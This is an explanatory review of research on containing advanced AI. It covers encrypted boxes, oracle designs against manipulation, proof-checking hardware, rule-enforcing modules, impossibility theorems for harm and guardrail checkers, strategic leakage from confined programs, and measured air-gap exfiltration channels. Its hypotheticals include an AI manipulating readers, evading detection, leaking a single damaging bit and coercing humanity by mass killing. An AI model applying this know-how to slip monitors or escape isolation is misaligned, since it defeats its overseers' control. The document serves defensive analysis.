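Under the four-bit pad, the ciphertext 1101 could stand for any of 16 messages, each under a different key. Suppose a machine without the key computes some yes-or-no function of the message and returns an encrypted reply. The owner can decrypt this one reply with each of the 16 keys and learn the function's value for all 16 messages. The reply must therefore contain at least 16 bits, enough for a complete table of the function. For a 50-bit message, the reply would need more than a quadrillion bits.

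*Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons, 2014) proved that quantum methods do not avoid the problem. If secrecy is perfect and the result is always correct, the returned state needs at least log₂ N qubits, where N is the number of different operations the machine can be asked to perform. A scheme that allowed all (2ⁿ)! reversible operations on n ordinary bits would need about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ qubits for n = 50.

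Accepting slightly imperfect secrecy does not help much. Lai and Chung (2017), in *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, also found that a fully homomorphic scheme of this kind needs exponential overhead. Newman gives the bound as

2ⁿ × (1 − H(ε)),

where ε limits how much any two ciphertexts may differ and H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, which is a serious leak, the bound is still 53 per cent of 2ⁿ.

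These theorems do not rule out every perfect box, because their bound depends on N, the number of operations the machine can choose between. A box could always run the same interpreter for the same number of steps, with the AI program as part of the encrypted message. N would then be 1, making log₂ N equal to 0, so the bound would exclude nothing. Similarly, Newman leaves open whether an efficient "levelled" scheme, which handles only programs up to a chosen size, could have strong information-theoretic security. Newman also cites evidence from complexity theory that perfect secrecy is impossible for one natural type of scheme with a single round of messages.

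The planned box fails because of where it puts the key, but whether a box of this kind could work is still an open question. The box's designer estimated that a superintelligence would find a flaw with about 95 per cent probability, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the finished design.

### Answers that people have to read

Most uses of a boxed system require people to read its output, and the output might manipulate them. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, studied this problem for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions.

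One of Armstrong's designs, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to remove the motive for manipulation. If a bank asks what a share will cost next week, there is, for example, a 1 in 100 chance that a device hides the answer from everyone, compares it with the actual price a week later, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Since only unread answers are rewarded, the oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read its answer. The design works only for questions whose answers a machine can eventually check. It also assumes that the oracle pursues this reward and cannot interfere with the device, but a badly trained system might pursue something else.

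Armstrong's other design limits how much the oracle can convey. If it has to choose from 16 prepared answers, each choice carries only four bits, and the people who write the list can exclude persuasive arguments. But a thousand such choices carry 4,000 bits, more than twice the 1,679 bits of the radio message that astronomers sent from Arecibo in 1974 to describe human beings and the solar system. An oracle whose goal covers only its current question has no reason to spread a message over many answers, so this design also depends on the system's goals.

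None of these restrictions can make a system give a useful answer. *Option control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers rewarding AI systems for cooperating. The reward has to be large enough to change the system's incentives but still worth giving. The system also has to believe it will receive the reward, and the post suggests that short-term rewards would be easier to make credible than long-term ones.

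### Hardware that runs only proven programs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose building the safeguard into the machines that an AI system would need. Every program would come with a mathematical proof that it meets a given specification, and the hardware would not run any program without one. AI systems could write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker. A person can inspect the checker because it can be very short, and one existing checker has about 300 lines of code.

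Under one proposal, software and machines would require a proof of safety before acting. For example, terrorists might want an AI system to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the terrorists would have to get past several independent checks. Computer chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens, and a regulator could stop an AI system by no longer issuing them.

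Tegmark and Omohundro rely on mathematical proof because no program, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible for it. Finding the proofs looked like a major obstacle in 2023, because people had needed enormous effort to verify the operating-system kernel seL4. The obstacle is now considerably smaller because Claude can check new research results in Lean. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, people would write the specifications with help from AI. They suggest starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. They also expect that most of the proven programs will not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. Someone would first have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code.

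Hardware is the least developed part of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, and they list a rigorous theory of provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve. A proof about a chip applies to a model of the chip, which may differ from the physical device. They mention a hidden component that researchers added to a chip design, which slowly stores charge when a rare instruction runs and eventually gives an attacker access. A proof about the intended circuit would not cover it. They also want proofs that sensors detect every physically possible attack, but this requires a complete list of such attacks, which we do not have. Erasing the cryptographic keys when a sensor detects tampering keeps them from the attacker, but it also gives the attacker an easy way to disable the machine.

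Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AI. They reason that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may well find. This standard is too strict, because a violation can exist without anyone, however capable, having a realistic chance of finding it. For example, their hardware would check digital signatures, and a forger can always guess a valid signature, so no proof can show that forgery is impossible. At best, a proof can show that forgery is very unlikely, and for the usual signature schemes even this depends on a hardness assumption.

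### A fixed set of rules between the system and the world

Governable AI, a 2025 design by Wang and colleagues, puts a simple checking module between the AI system and the equipment it controls. In their example, the AI system drives a car but has no direct connection to the steering or brakes. It sends each command to the module, which checks it against a set of rules. If the steering angle is too large for the current speed, the module reduces it to the maximum allowed. The module can also block a dangerous command entirely.

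Experts on the equipment write the rules and sign them digitally on a computer that stays offline. The module checks the signature before loading the rules, and a security chip checks the module itself in the same way. The rules can also require signatures from several people, a form of threshold control.

Wang and colleagues prove that only acceptable commands reach the equipment, even if the AI system has infinite intelligence. They assume that the AI system runs on a separate device, that it cannot attack the hardware physically, and that people can write adequate rules. In the proof, the last assumption is that there are rules that turn every possible command into an acceptable one, which is already most of the conclusion. The remaining steps show that the module and rules in use are the ones that people signed. This result is useful against tampering, but it doesn't show that the rules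 are good.

The module's simplicity also limits what it can enforce. Wang and colleagues restrict its decisions to functions that keep no memory, to make the module easier to verify. In the bank, a rule against payments above £10,000 would let through a thousand payments of £9,999, unless another trusted part of the system supplied the running total.

The proof also assumes perfect cryptography, in which two different files never have the same hash, the short number that the signer signs. But there are far more possible files than 256-bit hashes, so many files share each hash. Security depends on nobody being able to find a suitable pair, and an attacker with infinite intelligence and unlimited computing power could. A large quantum computer could also break the suggested signature schemes. Authentication tags like those of Carter and Wegman could remove these weaknesses, and they would be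 practical because the rule-makers rarely send anything and could deliver a random key by hand. But the module would then have to hold a secret key, and anyone who extracted it could forge new rules.

Wang and colleagues tested the module with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, which had to plan routes on simple maps. Each map size had 10 random maps, and the model tried each map 10 times:

| Map size | Success without the module | Success with the module |
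|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

Whenever the model tried to leave the road, the module rejected the move and prompted it to try again. This is good evidence that a simple filter can correct a weak planner when the rule is exact. In separate tests, the computer did not load altered files and blocked an unauthorised program from accessing the controls. None of the tests involved an AI system trying to get around the module.

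### RAND's hypothesis

In a 2025 RAND publication, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that reliable safeguards against an artificial superintelligence are feasible and sensible, though they don't claim that a perfect defence is possible. They argue that even a superintelligence has to obey certain limits, and that engineers could base security on these limits.

The limits come from computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world, which correspond roughly to computational, information-theoretic and physical security. Some are firmer than others. Shannon proved that the one-time pad has perfect secrecy, but the limits from complexity are mostly unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve, and AI systems refuted several of these assumptions in 2026. The physical limits are partly laws of nature, such as the speed of light,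 and partly estimates of what anyone could build.

In their scenario, Alice sends Bob a secret message and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it. Alice and Bob add layers of protection as AIvan's assumed abilities grow:

| Layer added | What it is meant to deny AIvan | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | Keys stored on a connected computer | Nobody reconnects or copies them |
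| Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves | Signals from the equipment | No gaps in the metal, and people who keep it closed |
| Post-quantum encryption | Attacks with a quantum computer | Hardness assumptions |
| One-time pad made from true randomness | Any benefit from better mathematics | A key that stays secret and is never reused |

The one-time pad protects well against an adversary with unlimited mathematical ability, but only partly against one that discovers new physics. No physical discovery could let AIvan recover the message from the ciphertext alone, but one might let it sense the key through the shielding or predict the source of randomness, and the pad would then give no protection.

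As with the bank's two officers, adding layers helps less if one event can defeat them all. Bob has to read the message eventually, and if AIvan can persuade him to repeat it, the four layers make no difference. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest sharing the secret among several people to make this harder.

Each layer is also meant to make AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and to make an attack more likely to be noticed. These safeguards are intended to "deny, delay, and expose" malicious actions, so that people have time to respond.

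### Objections to the hypothesis

The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that people have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND recommends. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, crossed an air gap. The commentary therefore rejects RAND's suggestion that many existing safeguards might also keep out "an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent".

These failures do not refute the underlying limits. Stuxnet crossed an air gap without violating any law of physics, and nobody has ever broken a properly used one-time pad. But RAND's hypothesis is about practical safeguards, which people build and operate. If ordinary attackers regularly find mistakes in them, a superhuman attacker should find more, so the objection seems right about existing installations. It has less force against new ones designed from the start to resist such an attacker.

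Time is another problem. According to the RAND commentary, defenders must evaluate security "repeatedly and thoroughly", which could take years. If AI systems went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months, defenders would still be evaluating safeguards against the previous generation. They can avoid some of this delay by starting early. A safeguard with an information-theoretic proof shouldn't need a new proof for every model, though its hardware and staff would still need checking.

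Another question in the commentary is how much of the world would need protection. An AI system might kill one per cent of the population to frighten the rest into submitting, and it could try to do so with existing weapons, poisoned water, nuclear power plants or hacked cars. Protecting a society is harder than protecting Alice and Bob's single message, because a society has a vast number of targets and the attacker can choose the weakest. According to the commentary, protecting targets would still have a great advantage, because it would work against any AI system, including one run by a criminal or a careless company. The commentary supports a serious effort to reduce the number of people who control dangerous weapons and infrastructure, and to require more people to agree before anyone can use them.

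Perhaps only another superintelligent system could stop one, because human guards might be too slow or fail to recognise an attack while watching it. Wang and colleagues note that people need at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action, and a 3 GHz processor core goes through 300 million cycles in that time. This objection is much stronger for defences that depend on monitoring and response than for a one-time pad, a steel wall or a fixed checking module, which don't have to react to the attacker or understand it. An AI guard might be fast enough, but its owners would need a reason to trust it, which brings back the original problem.

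### When delay and detection are enough

RAND's answer to many of these objections is that a safeguard can succeed without holding forever, if it delays the attacker or exposes it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, exposes the attacker with probability d, and otherwise leaves it free to try again. Its chance of succeeding before it is exposed is

p / (p + d).

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding (p) and a 10 per cent chance of being caught (d), the attacker eventually succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. If it finds a quieter method that lowers d to 0.1 per cent, it succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. A new layer that halves both p and d slows the attacker but doesn't change its chance of eventual success.

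This supports RAND's emphasis on detection, but it also shows how much the defense depends on keeping d high against an attacker that is good at hiding. The alarms need at least as much protection as the secret. A separate device that only receives data and prints it on paper would be harder to tamper with than a log on the computer under attack, though the attacker might still learn to act in ways that look normal in the record.

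Delay is useful only if the defenders can use the time to respond. An hour may be enough if the attacker needs a day and somebody can cut the power to the only machine it runs on, but an hour helps little if copies are running elsewhere or the staff must first convince a manager who doesn't believe the alarm. The defenders also have to detect the attack before the harm is irreversible. A bank may be able to recover a fraudulent payment the next morning, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

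RAND's answer therefore works best against attacks that are slow, visible and reversible. Defenders need p itself to be extremely small when they are protecting a secret that must never leak or a weapon that must never be used. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say researchers still have to formalise and test the hypothesis. A good test would measure p, d and the defenders' response time for a particular safeguard against the most capable attacker available.

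## Theorems on what containment cannot guarantee

A test can show how well one safeguard holds against one attacker, whereas several theorems concern what no safeguard can do. Most of these theorems show that no checker can correctly sort every program into harmful and harmless. This is narrower than proving that a superhuman AI system is impossible to contain, which is how some readers interpret them.

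### A test for harm would solve the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) starts from Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that it would get wrong. The program would run the predictor on its own code and then do the opposite, looping forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopping if the prediction was "loops forever".

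Suppose now that a company has a perfect test for harm, which always finishes and is always right. It could use the test to find out whether any program T stops:

1. Write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
2. Apply the harm test to the new program, without running it.
3. If the test finds the new program harmful, T stops. If it finds the program harmless, T runs forever.

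This would work for every T, which contradicts Turing's result. Testing for harm is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly.

To extend their result about harm to containment, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program. They also define containment strictly, requiring a control to block the system when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. By this definition, a machine locked in a vault forever is not contained, because the vault also blocks its harmless actions. The published version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), concludes that the best we can hope for is a small but positive error rate. But all the errors could be refusals of harmless programs. A control that refuses everything never lets harm through, so the practical question is how much useful work a cautious control can allow.

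### Proving one program safe

In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge answered that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, it noted, yet people can prove Pythagoras' theorem. An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the point. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 tiny machines, with only five internal states each, would run forever, but they could not prove it. An online collaboration settled all of these cases in 2024, although the general problem remains undecidable.

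Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence needs a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER counters that its designers could still build it not to run arbitrary subroutines. CSER seems right about the logic, since designers using a fully general language can still limit themselves to programs that can be verified.

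*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether it is aligned. But engineers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. The theorem doesn't establish whether any of these systems would be as capable as a modern neural network, and it assumes a precise standard of alignment.

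According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given system of axioms. A verifier's acceptance of a proof does not guarantee safety unless the verifier accepts only valid proofs.

### Rulebooks for a gatekeeper

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines how many safe programs a gatekeeper must turn away. In its setting, an AI assistant writes programs and the gatekeeper, who can read the code, decides which may run. The rules are fixed and concern only what an observer can see a program do. For each verdict, the gatekeeper needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.

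| Rule | Does every violation have checkable evidence? | Does every compliant program have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of the safe opening proves a violation, but a record of a thousand steps without one doesn't rule out a violation at the next step. Under the second rule, even a violation can be impossible to prove. If one report is shorter than the other, it may be finished or still in progress. Similarly, a request that hasn't been answered yet may be answered later.

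A short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. The program is safe to run if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November. New proofs would help the defender here, because each one lets the gatekeeper admit more programs.

No rulebook that certifies only safe programs can certify all of them. Given any such rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Certifying the program would therefore make it unsafe, so the rulebook never does, and the program searches forever without touching the safe. The gatekeeper loses very little by rejecting this program, since it does nothing useful. The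 theorem doesn't establish how many useful programs a good rulebook would miss.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can check any rule by running the program in a sandbox until the time is up. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this, because a program could run the checker on itself and, if it got a verdict early enough, do the opposite of what the checker predicted. For programs with m bits of memory, the work of checking can grow like 2ᵐ, which soon becomes infeasible.

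Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running the programs for 128 steps exposed every one known to be unsafe. This is reassuring about accidents, but a superhuman adversary would not write programs at random.

The gatekeeper can still guarantee something useful, but it needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. A bank that needs only one simple form of payment program can admit that form and refuse everything else. Pérez-Acle gives the working example of eBPF, whose verifier admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out admitting only programs proven safe, but a gatekeeper that does this will also refuse some safe programs.

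### Agents that use tools

In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) model an AI agent as a language model that repeatedly has a computer run programs and reads the results. Without defining harm, they take one program as dangerous and count every program that computes the same function as equally dangerous. No finite blacklist covers these programs, because there are infinitely many. No filter can block all of them and nothing else, and every reliable method of certifying agents fails to certify some safe ones. The title is stronger than the theorems, since Franco and Gershenson accept that people may be able to build safe agents.

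Their result on whitelists is a more direct problem for gatekeepers. A list of approved tools gives little protection if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs supplied to it as data. Even a flawless interpreter can run a dangerous program, so a gatekeeper who admits only proven programs must also require proof for every program the interpreter receives.

Real agents have limited memory and running time, so a checker that can recognise each dangerous request can determine whether an agent will ever make one. It can do this by simulating the agent, which must eventually stop or repeat itself, but the simulation may take far too long. If the agent's memory holds ten entries, each with ten possible values, a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may have to examine just over 10 billion memory states.

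Deciding whether the agent is safe is hard even with access to its code, because the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that Shamir's interactive proofs can handle, so a cooperative prover with enough computing power could in principle convince a much weaker checker that the agent is safe.

Two safe agents can also make an unsafe pair. Suppose the first sends the number 7 and stops, and the second runs a dangerous program only if it receives a 7. Each is safe on every input when it runs alone, but together they always do harm. A stricter test that requires an agent to be safe whatever messages it receives would reject the second one. But agents could still divide a dangerous computation into parts that are harmless separately, and a monitor that sees only one agent would pass its part, so the whole system has to be checked.

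### A theorem about prompts

Companies also try to block dangerous requests before a language model answers them. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of NIST adapts a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and concludes that some prompts will evade any set of such guardrails.

The proof considers statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some of them. If the checker could prove it for one, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the prompt in that proof. For n equal to a million, the program needs only about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for the search. It would be far shorter than a million bits, but it would print a prompt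 proven to require a longer program, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore cannot prove any of these statements once n is large enough.

This is sound reasoning about the length of programs, but it doesn't show that any prompt gets past the guardrails. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". A simple filter enforces this policy perfectly, even though the theorem applies to it. The filter can't prove how long a program must be to print a prompt, but it doesn't need to do that to check whether the prompt contains a word.

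Vassilev also gives a version of the theorem for prompts of limited length, which has the same gap. The informal case is stronger: language is ambiguous, a few rules must cover an enormous number of possible prompts, and attackers keep finding new prompts that get past the rules. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for such prompts and updating the policy is sensible whether or not the theorem supports it.

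### Restricting actions whatever the program intends

A safeguard that blocks an action, as a guard does by holding a safe door shut, doesn't have to predict whether a program will attempt it. The halting argument and Pérez-Acle's theorem therefore don't apply to this kind of safeguard.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) characterises exactly which rules such a guard can enforce. Each violation must occur at a definite action, and the guard must be able to recognise acceptable sequences of actions from what it can store. For example, it can enforce a daily limit on total payments if it keeps a running total, but it cannot enforce "eventually answer every customer", because no single action breaks that rule. The theorem takes as given the guard's basic judgements, such as whether a payee is genuine. Ray also notes that an agent may behave differently once a guard starts blocking it, so error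 rates measured without the guard can mislead.

Franco and Gershenson's interpreter is much less worrying behind such a guard. The agent may compute anything as long as the results cannot affect anything outside. But people usually want some of the results, and even actions the guard permits can carry information.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In Lampson's confinement problem, a customer wants to keep confidential data from the owner of the program that processes it, although the owner has to receive a bill. Lampson wanted to confine any program without judging it first. A hostile program might get stuck while trying to escape, but that is acceptable as long as it leaks nothing.

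Under Lampson's rules, the program can keep no memory between jobs, and any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well. The operating system must be trusted, and must stop the program from leaving data in shared storage. The program could still leak data through legitimate outputs, such as the bill, and through covert channels. For these, Lampson proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program's owner can observe. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or refuse the job. The operating system makes the program's running time match the customer's specification, slowing the program down if necessary.

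Masking works well when the customer can calculate the bill. If she can only tell whether it looks plausible, the program has some freedom to choose the amount. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept a leak but limit its size. A short list of permitted amounts would limit the leak, much as the list of prepared answers did for Armstrong's oracle.

### One bit can answer the question that matters

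Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts such limits as correct but denies that they limit harm. Suppose a program holds a patient's record of ten million bits and can leak only one. A randomly chosen bit would tell the program's owner almost nothing, but one bit is enough to tell the owner whether the patient has a particular disease.

The program and its owner don't have to use any of their allowance of bits to agree on which question the message answers, if it is obvious to both which fact would do the most damage. An ordinary program has no reason to pick that fact, but a strategic one does, because it reasons about what its owner will do with the message. The limit on bits still holds, since coding theory always allowed for clever compression by the sender. But it is a mistake to assume that the sender won't spend those bits on the most damaging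 disclosure.

Researchers who study quantitative information flow had already distinguished the size of a leak from the harm it does. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) measures a leak by dividing the attacker's expected gain after it by the expected gain before it. If the leak's min-capacity, a worst-case measure, is one bit, the leak can at most double any expected gain, provided the gains are never negative. Doubling the chance of guessing a ten-digit code hardly matters. But if an attacker can win £10 million by guessing whether two companies will merge, and the odds are even, doubling the expected gain turns an expected £5 million into a certain £10 million.

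If a wrong guess would cost the attacker £10 million, even the limit on the ratio disappears. Without the leak, the expected gain from betting is zero, so the attacker may as well stay out, but the leak guarantees a win of £10 million. A single leaked bit can therefore remove the uncertainty that was deterring an attack.

### When a leakage limit does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, and a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of them holds:

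- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The first is hard to establish for a trained AI system, because nobody has a complete specification of its behaviour. The second is doubtful if the receiver is another copy of the system, or even someone who has read the same books. It is more plausible when nobody outside is waiting for a message.

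The third concerns how much information a channel carries, which defenders may be able to control, but keeping it slightly below the entropy of the fact being protected is not enough. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit, yet a channel that carries 0.9 bits can let the receiver guess it correctly almost 99 per cent of the time. Even 0.1 bits can raise the chance from 50 to about 68 per cent. Schroeder de Witt accounts for this elsewhere in the note by requiring the channel to carry almost no information about the fact. The entropy can also be far below one bit. For whether a patient has a disease that affects one in a hundred, it is only 0.08 bits.

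The condition is much easier to meet when the harm requires leaking many bits. If a thief needs most of a ten-million-bit engineering drawing to build the machine, a total limit of a thousand bits protects the design very well. The same limit would still allow a thousand yes-or-no answers about the company's customers.

Greater capability may help the defender find and narrow channels, but it also helps the sender choose what to send through them. Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends limiting what the parties can achieve with the communication that remains. For example, one bit could tell an accomplice at the bank when to make a fraudulent transfer. Requiring a second officer to approve the transfer limits the damage even if the signal arrives intact.

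## Measured leakage and recorded breaches of isolated systems

To limit what a confined program can send, defenders have to know every path out of the room and how much data each one can carry. In laboratories, researchers have measured many paths that use sound, light, heat or radio waves. Security companies have studied malicious software, or malware, that reached isolated computers in real attacks, and practically all of it travelled on USB drives.

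### What isolation consists of

An air-gapped machine has no network connection, but it still has a power cable, gives off heat and radio waves, and needs people to install its software and collect its results. Serious isolation therefore has to cover the room, cables and staff too.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could build such isolation around an AI model. It is mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The machines sit in a soundproofed enclosure without gaps and, wherever safety codes allow, without windows. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and filtering stops anyone from learning about the computation by monitoring the power lines. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones stay outside. People enter through two interlocking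 doors, and at least two authorised people must always be present. If an alarm goes off, guards have 5 minutes to respond where protected material lies in the open, or 15 minutes where it is in approved safes.

Some isolated machines still have to exchange data with the outside. A data diode carries data in only one direction, for example because one end has only a transmitter and the other only a receiver. A diode facing inwards would let the bank feed share prices to its AI system without giving the system a way to reply. One facing outwards would let the system report results without letting anyone outside send it commands. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using diodes in data centres that would run trained models and protect them from the most capable states. A data centre that answers questions needs a link in each direction, so diodes cannot stop a model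 from hiding information in its answers. But they force traffic through a few known points, where other equipment can inspect it or slow it down. According to RAND, engineers could build these centres today with proven technology. Their fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for many ordinary uses.

The usual alternative to a link is removable media, such as USB drives. Under the draft standard, incoming data stays in a separate area until automatic screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues accept that no existing screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker who hides harmful content in data meant for an AI model.

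Isolation may also depend on encryption. The draft lets one air-gapped network span several sites joined by encrypted links, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. The second device protects the link if the first has a fault, but not against a mathematical attack on a cipher that both use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. They set stricter rules for the machines that hold the weights, which are grouped into enclaves. Each enclave must stay in a single building, and no network may directly connect two enclaves.

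### Leakage in the laboratory

*A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 ways of getting data out of an isolated computer. In each, malware on the computer varies a physical signal that a nearby receiver picks up. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a much faster channel, which uses radio waves from a video cable. It peaked at 8.1 million bits a second and reached 208 metres in separate tests, according to The Hacker News (*New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions*, 2026).

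The last two columns of the table show how long some of these channels would take, at their published rates, to send a 256-bit encryption key or two terabytes of data. Two terabytes is the size of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights.

| Signal | Distance | Published rate | 256-bit key | Two terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 40 cm | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 230 million years |
| Fan noise | Up to 8 m | 900 bits an hour | 17 minutes | 2 million years |
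| Infrared light | Tens of metres | 20 bits a second | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |
| Power-supply noise | Up to 5 m | 50 bits a second | 5 seconds | 10,000 years |
| Radio from a video cable | Up to 208 m, measured separately | 8.1 million bits a second | 32 millionths of a second | 23 days |

All five could deliver the key within two days, but only the video cable could deliver the weights in any useful time.

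Laboratory conditions favour the attacker. Park and colleagues assume that malware is already running, that a receiver is within range and that nothing interferes with the signal. They expect much lower rates in practice, partly because the malware has to avoid being noticed. But a more sensitive receiver can extend the range of infrared light from tens of metres to hundreds of metres or even kilometres, so the published distances are not physical limits. Small research teams achieved these figures, and a more capable attacker with better receivers and decoders would probably do better.

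Only three of the 16 methods work in both directions. But *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) showed that some simple electronic devices with no radio can still pick up radio signals, which might let an attacker send commands in.

### Shielding and its limits

Shielding that stops radio signals from leaving a device can also stop them from entering. *Talking to the Airgap* tested a circuit board unshielded, in a plastic case, in the same case wrapped in aluminium foil, and in a purpose-built shielding box, and confirmed that shielding can help keep signals out. Robust shielding is hard to achieve in practice because engineers have to test every path by which a signal might get in. Defenders can also monitor the radio spectrum for unusual signals, or jam it constantly.

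A formula of Shannon's shows what shielding can achieve against even the cleverest sender. If a channel has bandwidth B, and the signal reaches the receiver with power S amid random noise of power N, the channel can reliably carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits a second, whatever code the sender uses. With a bandwidth of 10 million hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the limit is 10 million bits a second. If shielding then cuts the signal's power by a factor of a million, the limit falls to about 14 bits a second. Two terabytes would take 35,000 years, but a 256-bit key would still take only 18 seconds. An attacker could raise the limit by moving the receiver closer or finding a quieter one.

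Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through metal enclosures that block radio waves, and one such channel in Park and colleagues' survey sent 256 bits in 6 seconds over 1 to 1.5 metres. Keeping other devices several metres away is probably a better defence against it than adding more metal. Some organisations ban loudspeakers, but fans, disks and power supplies also make sounds that can carry data. For the video-cable channel, SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) recommends fibre-optic video links and shielding, but lists keeping malware off the machine as the most important defence.

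Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on US government standards:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TEMPEST/1-92 | Laboratory tests for signals that equipment gives off by accident |
| NSA 94-106 | Enclosures that block radio waves |
| ICD 705 and ICS 705-1 | Rooms for highly sensitive intelligence, including walls, alarms, soundproofing and access |
| CNSSI 7003 | Cables between protected areas, with hardened conduit and alarms |

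They have not settled whether racks of AI chips need the full NSA shielding specification or a reduced one.

### What has crossed real air gaps

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated system, arrived on a USB device. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, operatives got the device into a Windows computer, where the worm exploited a flaw and set off events that destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Many believe that US and Israeli teams led the operation. A limit on outbound data would not have protected the centrifuges, because the worm did its damage inside the plant.

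The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware that could communicate across an air gap. Every one used USB drives to cross it, and ESET found no case of hidden transmission by sound, light, heat or radio. In most cases, the attackers remotely infected a computer with internet access, and the malware copied itself to USB drives plugged into it. Someone later used one of those drives on the isolated network, unknowingly carrying the malware across. In a few cases, the evidence pointed to a collaborator on site who ran the malware deliberately and collected the stolen data. About half of the 17 could only send data out, while the others also let the attackers send commands in.

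The record is probably incomplete. Isolated computers do not send reports to security companies, and several of the 17 sets of malware were active for years before anyone exposed them. ESET knew three of them only from leaked documents. Hidden radio signals may be harder to discover than an infected drive, which investigators can examine afterwards. Even if the 17 were a random sample and 16 per cent of all such malware used hidden signals, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none among the 17. ESET's definition also leaves out some simple thefts, such as an employee photographing a screen.

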